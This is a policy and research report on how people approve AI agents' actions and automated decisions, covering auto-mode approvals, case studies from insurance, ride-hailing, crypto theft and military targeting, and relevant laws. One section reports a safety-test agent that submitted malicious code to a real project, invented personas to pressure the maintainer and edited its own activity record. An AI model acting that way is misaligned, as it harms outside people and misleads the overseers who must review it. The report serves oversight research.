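Anthropic would have software review routine actions instead of people, with fixed prohibitions on some, such as sending secrets outside the company. In Claude Code's auto mode, manual approval returns after the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic wrote in its original account of auto mode that it is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

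Wang and colleagues reply that only the user knows what she intended. A model has to infer her wishes from a vague request, and even a more capable model cannot know a preference she never expressed. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. Wang and colleagues therefore want to improve approvals by having software draft rules and filter out clearly safe actions, while a person keeps the final say.

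Yang and colleagues' results support the first part of this argument, because most errors came from rules the user had not stated. They also weaken the case for asking about each action, because one sentence at the start prevented most of the errors. When the agents themselves received that sentence before starting work, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts. Writing "delete only my own files" expresses a user's intent as surely as refusing 50 deletions, and is less likely to be affected by fatigue.

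Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice, noting that none of the 21 systems relied on a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. That argument is no longer persuasive because Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, in which a model makes much the same judgment.

Wang and colleagues cite browser warnings as a precedent for improving human decisions. In the 2000s, most people ignored warnings that a website's security certificate was invalid, and designers responded with simpler language, fewer warnings and safer defaults. Wang and colleagues say that users click through more than 90% of such warnings, but the study they cite for this figure was about security analysts and their alarms. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study covered more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only a third of Firefox's, which shows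 that habituation depends partly on how warnings are designed.

The later redesign of Chrome's warning is less encouraging for evidence packets. Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that many more people heeded the new warning, but that it was still not well understood. The design visually promoted the safe choice, which works for a browser because leaving the site is nearly always safe. An approval screen that steered clerks towards refusing would also hold up genuine payments.

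Mitchell and colleagues object to how both approvals and agents are built. Like Bainbridge, they argue that automation erodes the skills its overseers need, so giving a tired approver better information will not be enough. They recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch, and that at high-stakes moments agents ask the approver a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also recommend that employers add breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. These proposals draw on research on other kinds of automation, and their effect on the approval of agents' actions still needs testing.

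All three positions let software handle some routine actions and leave the most consequential ones to people. They differ over the many actions in between, where the best choice depends on where to find the information needed to decide. Software can hold invoice 4471 without anyone's judgment because the rule on changed bank details is in the company's policy and the missing call-back is evident from its call log. Only a traveller knows whether she wants her assistant to phone the airport, so the assistant has to ask her, preferably before it starts.

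In some cases, a person must still weigh evidence that no rule covers, such as a supplier's odd explanation for its new account. Anthropic's trial has little bearing on these cases because it compared software with people who read bare commands. A fairer trial would randomly assign working approvers to bare prompts, evidence packets or an automated check, and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals in each group.

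### Measuring approvers with planted cases

Such a comparison needs requests that the researchers know are wrong. Anthropic's trial supplied them safely by changing only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran, even when someone approved it. An accounts office could similarly add a fake payment that the software discards whatever the clerk decides.

Planted cases accumulate slowly. If one request in 50 is planted and a clerk handles 40 an hour, she needs 25 hours to see 20 of them. If she catches 12, her measured catch rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. That range is too wide to judge one clerk, though a company could pool results from many clerks to compare two screens. The company would also have to track how many proper requests the clerks refuse.

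Frequent plants distort the catch rate they are used to measure. If 2% of real requests are fraudulent, planting another 2% doubles the rate at which clerks see a bad one, which may make them more alert. A company could keep the plants permanently to keep clerks alert, but the measured catch rate might not hold without them.

Mitchell and colleagues list possible signs of fading attention that are easier to collect than results from planted errors and can be tracked alongside them. Reviews may get shorter while approvals stay constant, disagreements may become rarer as a shift goes on, or an approver may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But reviews also get shorter as people gain skill, and the signs are easy to fake once they become targets. For example, a clerk can leave a record open on her screen without reading it.

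The meaning of a missed planted error depends on the kind of error. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so missing one suggested poor attention or poor understanding. If a false invoice looks exactly like a genuine one on a bare prompt, missing it points to a fault in the screen. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for approvers who miss planted errors, but none of these would help a clerk whose screen leaves out the call-back.

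## Case reports from insurance, employment, finance and war

Few organisations plant errors to test their approvers. Most learn of a bad approval from someone it harmed, a journalist or a court. The five cases below involve real decisions with more at stake than in most experiments. Only one involves an AI agent. The others involve simpler software or disputed accounts of AI, and the theft from the exchange Bybit did not depend on AI. But in each case, the organisation or its critics said that a person had to agree before the action went ahead.

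### Insurance claims denied in batches

In autumn 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, had signed the refusal. In March 2023 *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a news investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

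Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses that justify it. Cigna can pay automatically if the two match; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the denial. The proposed action here is the denial, so an unsafe approval means signing a wrong denial.

Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said that signing 50 took 10 seconds. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, over more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022.

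Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but give no alternative. Even if that figure is wrong, a doctor who spent 20 eight-hour days doing nothing but reviewing 60,000 denied claims would have had less than ten seconds for each.

The two sides also disagree about what the doctors saw. Cigna's lawyers list the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Their list does not include the patient's medical record. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender.

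If the doctor only has to confirm that the codes fit the policy, the signature adds nothing, because the software has already checked that. Deciding whether a particular patient needed a test may require the patient's record as well as the codes. An independent doctor who read van Terheyden's record found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

On van Terheyden's first appeal, another Cigna doctor looked at the records but applied the wrong standard. He upheld the denial because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test.

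The doctors also had little incentive to slow down. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Former executives said an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. On those figures, a full review would have cost more than the denial saved, so the system made financial sense only if the doctors spent almost no time on each case.

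Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits in March 2025 but let part of the suit continue. The surviving claims allege that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and competed unfairly. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. Those documents may show how long the doctors took.

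### Drivers who were not heard

Cigna's doctors could compare each claim with a coverage policy. Fraud by a ride-hailing driver is harder to judge from a screen, because a driver may take an odd route to cheat or to avoid a closed road. Uber's software flagged four drivers for fraud, and the company closed their accounts. The drivers challenged the decisions in court in Amsterdam.

Uber said that people had made the final decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then examined the case. Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's summary of the first ruling, *March 2021*, adds that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

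In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the first court's decision on this point and held that for three of the drivers the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The reviewers worked in Krakow, and according to the AI Incident Database the drivers had no opportunity to be heard.

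The fourth driver's case came out differently because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. Like a call-back to confirm a changed bank account, an interview brings in evidence from outside the system that raised the question. For example, a driver might explain that the police had closed a road, which the reviewer can check. Uber still closed this driver's account, and the interview does not prove that the decision was right.

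Uber had to show that its review was meaningful, and it failed to do so for three drivers. The employees may still have studied the trip records carefully without documenting it. The court also did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Requiring two employees to agree adds little protection if both read the same flag and trip data, as Olson found with airline crews.

The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers more information about the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied for two of the drivers and put the penalty accrued so far at €584,000. The drivers' union ADCU says Uber supplied only more detail about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

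A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over driver deactivations. CNIL, France's data protection authority, had passed on the original complaint. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and in deactivations for low ratings, so this case, unlike the earlier one, did not concern rubber-stamping. Uber said in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that it would appeal, that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

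### A screen that showed a different transfer

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit in the largest known cryptocurrency theft. The wallet required approval from several people, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. Uber's reviewers could have asked for more evidence, but Bybit's approvers were shown false evidence.

The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer from this wallet to another company wallet. Their screens showed the correct destination address, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the sending wallet. Bybit said in its first public statement that the attack had "masked the signing interface". The true instruction was present in the data the signers approved, but their signing devices did not display it in a form most people could understand.

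Bybit's statement did not say how long the signers looked at the screen, but more time would have made little difference. Extra signatures gave no protection because everyone relied on the same false display. The signers had good reason to protect the money and the authority to stop the transfer, but they did not have an accurate description of what they were signing.

This is a failure of binding. A digest would have helped only if someone had used software the thieves did not control to compare the transaction being signed with the transfer on the screen. A separate device could also have translated the data into a consequence statement such as "This would change who controls the wallet", which would have given a signer expecting an ordinary transfer an obvious reason to refuse.

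Bybit told customers it could cover the loss and borrowed ether to keep paying withdrawals. Five days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to North Korea.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

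By these accounts, the officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the system's choice. The sources also said that the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Confirming that the target is a man catches an error only when the system has pointed to a woman. A man whom the system has mistaken for a militant passes the check, even if the officer spends two minutes on it instead of 20 seconds. To catch that mistake, the officer would have needed the underlying intelligence and time to read it.

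The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

The two accounts conflict about what the system was for. The rule requiring independent examination shows how officers were supposed to conduct the review, while the six officers described what they say happened. Their figure of 20 seconds comes from memory, whereas Cigna's average was calculated from a log. The officers' accounts agree with one another, but outsiders cannot check them against the targeting records. The officers said that strikes on homes killed the families of marked men, so a wrong approval did far more harm than in the other cases, and nobody could reverse it.

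### A harmful change that a maintainer refused

Review worked in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test with 122 runs of seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations.

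In the most serious sequence, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone may suggest a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change.

Someone else had already spotted the danger and posted a warning on the project's page. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his portfolio. The agent denied the problem from one account and used another to pose as an engineer in Germany who agreed that the change was clean. Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked his suspicion with the chatbot Claude and stood by the warning. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the change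 "for security reasons".

Unlike Bybit's signers, the maintainer could inspect the code and had been told what was wrong with it by a stranger who had nothing to gain from its acceptance. The engineer's support was worthless as evidence once it was clear that it came from the same source as the change. A maintainer who only counted opinions would have found two in favour and one against. Claude and Mythos 5 come from the same developer, so a checker from the agent's own model family can still be useful, although one success is little evidence of how often.

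Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear how long the decision took or how much it depended on Demir. He came across the change while job hunting, and a project can't count on that as a safeguard. AISI says that some of the agents' attempts came close to succeeding, and that they failed because of "human vigilance" rather than a reliable technical barrier.

When Demir challenged the change, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A later reviewer would have seen a cleaner history than Demir did. An approver therefore needs a record of earlier versions that the agent cannot alter, especially when someone has raised a doubt.

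AISI accepts that its own choices helped cause the incident. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, some task instructions were faulty, and nobody was watching the runs live. It is now adding tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. It says it does not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### What an evidence packet could have changed

These reviews could fail for reasons other than missing evidence, so the table lists evidence separately from the other conditions for a real decision. Where an organisation disputes its critics' account, the table uses the critics' account.

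| Case | Evidence | Time | Authority to refuse | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | No medical record | Seconds per claim (Cigna disputes this) | Yes, according to Cigna | Scorecards and savings favoured speed |
| Uber | No account from three drivers | Unknown | Yes, if both employees had to agree | Unknown |
| Bybit | False description of the transaction | No sign of a shortage | Yes | Strong reason to refuse a theft |
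| Gaza | No need to examine the intelligence | About 20 seconds (from officers' recollections) | Unclear | Officers described pressure for more targets |
| Open-source project | Code and a warning | Unknown | Yes | Invented users pressed for approval |

Bybit is the clearest case for a better approval screen. The signers lacked only an accurate description of the transaction, and a single sentence providing it might have stopped the theft.

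At Cigna, adding the medical record to the screen would have changed little while the doctors worked at that speed. If reading a record took three minutes, reading 60,000 would take 3,000 hours, or a month's work for about 19 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that individual reviews would mean hiring many more medical directors. A company unwilling to hire them could let software decide the claims that really depend only on codes, and send doctors the few in which the patient's condition could change the answer. It would then have to stop describing the software's decisions as a doctor's.

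In their account of Gaza, the officers described the same shortages of time and evidence, as well as a check that could not detect the most likely error. If a packet included the underlying intelligence, the number of targets per officer would also have to be limited, or the officer would have no time to read it.

In the Uber case, no screen could have shown the reviewers the missing evidence, because it did not exist until someone spoke to the driver. The reviewers needed an option to suspend the decision and ask the driver, like the call-back button in the payment packet, and an employer who gave them time to use it.

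### The approvals that nobody writes about

None of these cases gives an error rate, because nobody has a reason to sue or call a journalist when a doctor correctly signs a denial or a signer correctly approves a transfer. Bybit's signers may have approved hundreds of genuine transfers before the false one. Refusals are even harder to find. The public knows about the open-source maintainer only because AISI traced the agent's activity afterwards.

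Appeals give only a partial count of wrong refusals. A congressional committee noted in 2023 that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a later ProPublica article, so appeals overturned about 16% of all refusals. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to 96%, if every one was wrong. It is probably well inside that range, since people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, but these figures don't show where. The range is even wider for PxDx denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

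Police officers in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens each application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley, analysed more than 33,000 of these reviews. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one in ten applications within a minute of opening them.

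A judge reviewing a search warrant application is in much the same position as an approver reading an agent's rationale, although no AI is involved. The judge sees the officer's sworn account and hears nothing from the person whose home the police want to search. If the officer leaves out that an informant has lied before, the application may look the same as one based on a reliable informant, and spending longer reading it would not reveal the omission. The judge has some protection that an agent's rationale does not offer, because the officer swears to the account and can face consequences for lying.

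The Utah records include the uneventful approvals that case reports leave out, so they show that fast approval is common even outside scandals. They still don't show how many of the approvals were wrong. Officers may prepare sound applications because they know a judge will read them, in which case 98% could be the right approval rate. A one-minute review could also be enough for a short, familiar request. The approval rate for Claude Code's prompts doesn't show how many of those approvals were wrong either.

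Answering that question requires someone to review a random sample of decisions with more evidence than the approver had. At Cigna, independent doctors could read the full medical records behind 400 randomly chosen PxDx denials. If they judged 40 of them wrong, the error rate among signed denials would be about 10%, plus or minus roughly three percentage points. Calculating the medical directors' unsafe approval rate would also require counting the wrong denials they had caught and refused to sign. The internal spreadsheet that ProPublica saw had a column for the PxDx cases each doctor handled, and former Cigna doctors said that all of those cases were denials.

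## What laws and official guidance require an approver to see

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed batches of denials without opening any files, as former Cigna employees described, would not meet that requirement.

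Few laws are this specific about evidence. Some require only that a person take part in the decision, and others that the person understand the AI system, including where it tends to go wrong. The clerk could meet both requirements and still not find the missing call-back for invoice 4471, because neither requires her to see the call log. She needs a rule like California's, which requires the reviewer to look at the evidence for the individual decision.

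Even Senate Bill 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and does not require the insurer to show the medical record beside the proposed refusal. It also covers only judgments of medical necessity, so this rule does not apply when an insurer refuses a treatment because the policy excludes it.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that pays supplier invoices is not on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable its overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

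Most of these duties concern the system as a whole. For example, a recruiter may know that a screening tool handles unusual careers badly and still have no way to see why it rejected one applicant. The duty to enable correct interpretation might sometimes require showing the reasons for a decision, but the article does not mention the records behind it. All these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

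The duty on automation bias is the weakest of these protections, because people can know about a bias and still have it. In the trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, flawed advice still misled physicians who had taken a course on AI. The power to override is a stronger protection. Article 14 lets overseers disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

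Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article does not require them to use different evidence, so both could be misled by the same blurred photograph. EU or national lawmakers may lift the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

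None of these requirements apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to Article 14's wording.

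### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Official EU guidelines, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes, say that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", so having an employee confirm whatever the software decides is not enough. The reviewer must be competent, have the authority to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

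In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the agency gave it negative information about her. The German court that referred the case reported that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to a government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), this holds even when a person makes the final decision.

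The SCHUFA test concerns how heavily lenders rely on the score, whether or not that reliance is justified. A lender that refused every low-scoring applicant might have read each file and agreed with the score each time. To prove that its employees make real decisions, a lender would need to show what would change their minds, for example by pointing to low-scoring applicants who received loans because of other evidence.

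In February 2025 the Court held that a customer rejected because of an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

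The customer gets that explanation after the decision, so the ruling doesn't require companies to show a reviewer anything. But a company that must be able to explain each result to a customer already needs much of the information its reviewer should see beforehand.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions if the people affected can find out about a decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not list what the human involved must see, although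 ministers may make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

### What the Dutch regulator wants reviewers to see

The Dutch authority's guidance is much more detailed. The authority published a draft for consultation in March 2025, and Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the guidance that July. The guidance advises organisations on decisions about people, but much of it would also apply to a screen for approving an agent's actions.

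One of the draft's questions for employers is whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm. Reviewers with only the same data may judge it differently, but they will miss any fact it leaves out. In the draft's example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Reviewers may sometimes need to contact the person concerned. In the Amsterdam case, Uber had done this for only one of the four drivers.

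The draft warns against showing too much data, too little data, or numbers without context. A risk score of 0.5 means little to someone who does not know what produced it or how other people score. A red score may suggest guilt, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence how the reviewer interprets what they read afterwards. Even alphabetical order can matter, because a reviewer who works down a list of places may investigate people in Amsterdam more often than people in Zoetermeer.

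Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they notice. In another example, a manager sees at once that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system. The draft suggests letting reviewers correct data or request more data, and notes that a choice between "yes" and "no" can rule out a solution that a person would have found without the software.

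To keep the work from becoming routine, the authority suggests control questions, some decisions made without the algorithm, and random cases that the algorithm did not flag. With random cases in the queue, a reviewer cannot assume that everyone in it is suspect. An approver of an agent's payments is more likely to assume that every request is fine, so her queue would need planted bad requests instead. In the draft, the authority also suggests varying how results appear, but concedes that this could change the decision itself.

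### The US rule on clinical software

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. The software must meet four criteria: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and it must let the clinician "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

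The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, lists what a developer should provide to meet the fourth criterion. The right-hand column applies the list to the payment example:

| What the clinician should have | Equivalent for invoice 4471 |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Which payments the agent may prepare, and for whom |
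| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they must be | The records it must read, such as the invoice, the supplier record and the call log |
| A plain account of its method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies | How the agent checks payments, and how often it has missed altered bank details |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | The new account number and the missing call-back |

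The first three items describe the software in general and may go in its labelling, which a clinician might read once. The fourth must accompany the software's output for each patient, which makes it the closest official equivalent to the packet's fields for basis and missing evidence. The FDA also advises showing the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, much as the payment packet does.

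Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program counts as a device can depend on what it discloses. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out those that best match the patient. The depression program does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, so the FDA would regulate it as a device.

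A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer reports training it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but the clinician cannot see which facts the program took from the patient's record or which most influenced the result. This program is a device too, so a description of the system does not make up for missing information about the individual case.

The law lets a developer withhold the basis for its software's recommendations if it accepts regulation, which can include FDA review before the product goes on sale. In effect, the regulator examines the software when the clinician cannot examine its recommendations. Most companies that use agents in other fields have no outside regulator to do this.

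The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance removed most of the language under which urgent software automatically failed the third criterion. The FDA now weighs urgency and the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible. By the same reasoning, giving the clerk a full packet does not allow independent review if the clerk has only 90 seconds to read it.

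The rule concerns advice to a professional who then acts, whereas an approver releases an action that an agent has already prepared. It also addresses only whether the clinician could review the basis for the advice, but Kim and colleagues found that people often leave such evidence unopened.

### Amount and payee

EU payment law has the most exact rule about what a person must see before approving an action. The rule, which the industry calls dynamic linking, applies to most remote electronic payments. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which took effect in September 2019, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for that amount and payee. If malware redirects the payment after the payer has approved it, the code becomes invalid.

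The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Bybit's signers lacked this protection when thieves altered what they saw.

The rule for batches is weaker. If someone approves several payments at once, the code must be specific to the total and the listed payees. Read literally, this would not catch a change that moved money between listed payees but kept the total the same. Banks may also skip the procedure for some payments, including small ones, those to recipients the payer has marked as trusted, and those made through certain secure corporate systems.

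A valid code, like a matching digest, does not show that the payee is the right one. Since October 2025, a newer EU rule has required banks in the euro area to check whether the payee's name matches the account and to warn the payer of a mismatch before she authorises the transfer. A warning is far more likely when a fraudster has substituted an account, although an account opened under a similar name might pass. Businesses that submit several payments together, as the company does in its 18:00 payment run, may opt out of the check, but they then lose one of the few facts that could expose the fraud.

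### Singapore's advice on approval requests

Unlike the other texts, Singapore's framework deals specifically with requests to approve an agent's actions. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), announced the first version in January 2026, and version 1.5 followed in May. The framework is guidance and creates no legal duty. IMDA recommends approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may also set their own limits, such as approving every purchase above a certain amount.

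IMDA advises keeping requests short and avoiding long logs, and it suggests including the risk of the action or a confidence score. A confidence score helps only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. IMDA does not ask for the records behind the agent's reasons. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved more bad requests with a bare prompt than with a full log, so it would be a mistake for a company to take IMDA's advice as support for a bare prompt.

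IMDA also wants how approvers respond to suit the action. A person might approve or reject access to a database, edit a complex plan before it runs, or give written reasons before deciding on a high-risk action. IMDA advises companies to track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping.

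One of IMDA's case studies describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. When the agent proposes a complex command to copy a database, the user sees a plain explanation that the original database "will not be modified". This is close to a consequence statement, but it is written in the agent's voice and could be wrong. IMDA warns that a model's reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. CodeBuddy can also require new approval when a command resembles one the user has always allowed but looks suspicious, such as a routine download with an instruction to write a file added at the end.

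### Checking whether organisations comply

A legal requirement for human oversight is not evidence that it helps people catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess requirements such as effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a company trained its overseers in automation bias. To find out whether they catch errors, the inspector would need cases with planted errors or a second review with better evidence, and Article 14 sets no catch rate for comparison. According to the paper, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

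The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), sent to the national tax authority that August, examines the use of human review with more than 100 software tools that select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. The oldest tool dates from the mid-1990s. The tax authority reported that a person was involved with more than three quarters of the tools and that nobody was involved with almost 15%. It did not know whether anyone was involved with the rest.

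The regulator did not accept that a person's involvement was enough, and told the tax authority to establish whether that involvement was meaningful. It warned that a review might not be meaningful if the employee lacked relevant data, could not consider individual circumstances or was short of time. It also recommended comparing the software's selections with a random sample to check whether the software picked out some groups too often. A note from the tax authority (Belastingdienst) lists the regulator's concerns, including that human involvement was not always meaningful or that the tax authority could not yet show that it was.

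Not all of these tools need a human reviewer, because Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The figures come from the tax authority's own answers, and nobody measured how many wrong selections its employees caught. The courts in the Uber cases did not measure how often reviewers were right either. An organisation with good documentation could pass such a check even if its reviewers missed most errors.

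The table compares the packet for invoice 4471 with the closest provisions in these texts. The California, AI Act and EU payment entries are law, and the others are guidance. None of the texts requires the approver to see the original instruction word for word or a statement of the combined effect of the agent's steps. Both were among the main additions in Hossain and colleagues' more informative screens.

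| Packet field | Nearest demand |
|---|---|
| Exact action | EU payment rules: the amount and payee |
| Instruction and policy, word for word | No direct match. FDA: the clinical guidelines behind a recommendation |
| Present state and what would change | California: the patient's history and circumstances, but not what a refusal would change |
| Rationale | FDA: how the software's logic applied to this patient. Dutch Data Protection Authority: the factors behind a risk score |
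| Basis | California: the patient's clinical information. Dutch Data Protection Authority: all relevant data. FDA: the inputs and studies used |
| Consequence | IMDA: the risk of the action, stated briefly |
| Missing or contrary evidence | FDA: missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. EU payment rules: a warning if the payee's name does not match the account |
| Reach, reversibility and silence | IMDA: approval before irreversible actions, and refusal by default if nobody can be reached |
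| Options | AI Act: disregard, override, reverse or stop. Dutch Data Protection Authority: correct the data or request more. IMDA: edit the plan |
| Binding | EU payment rules: a code that any change to the amount or payee makes invalid |
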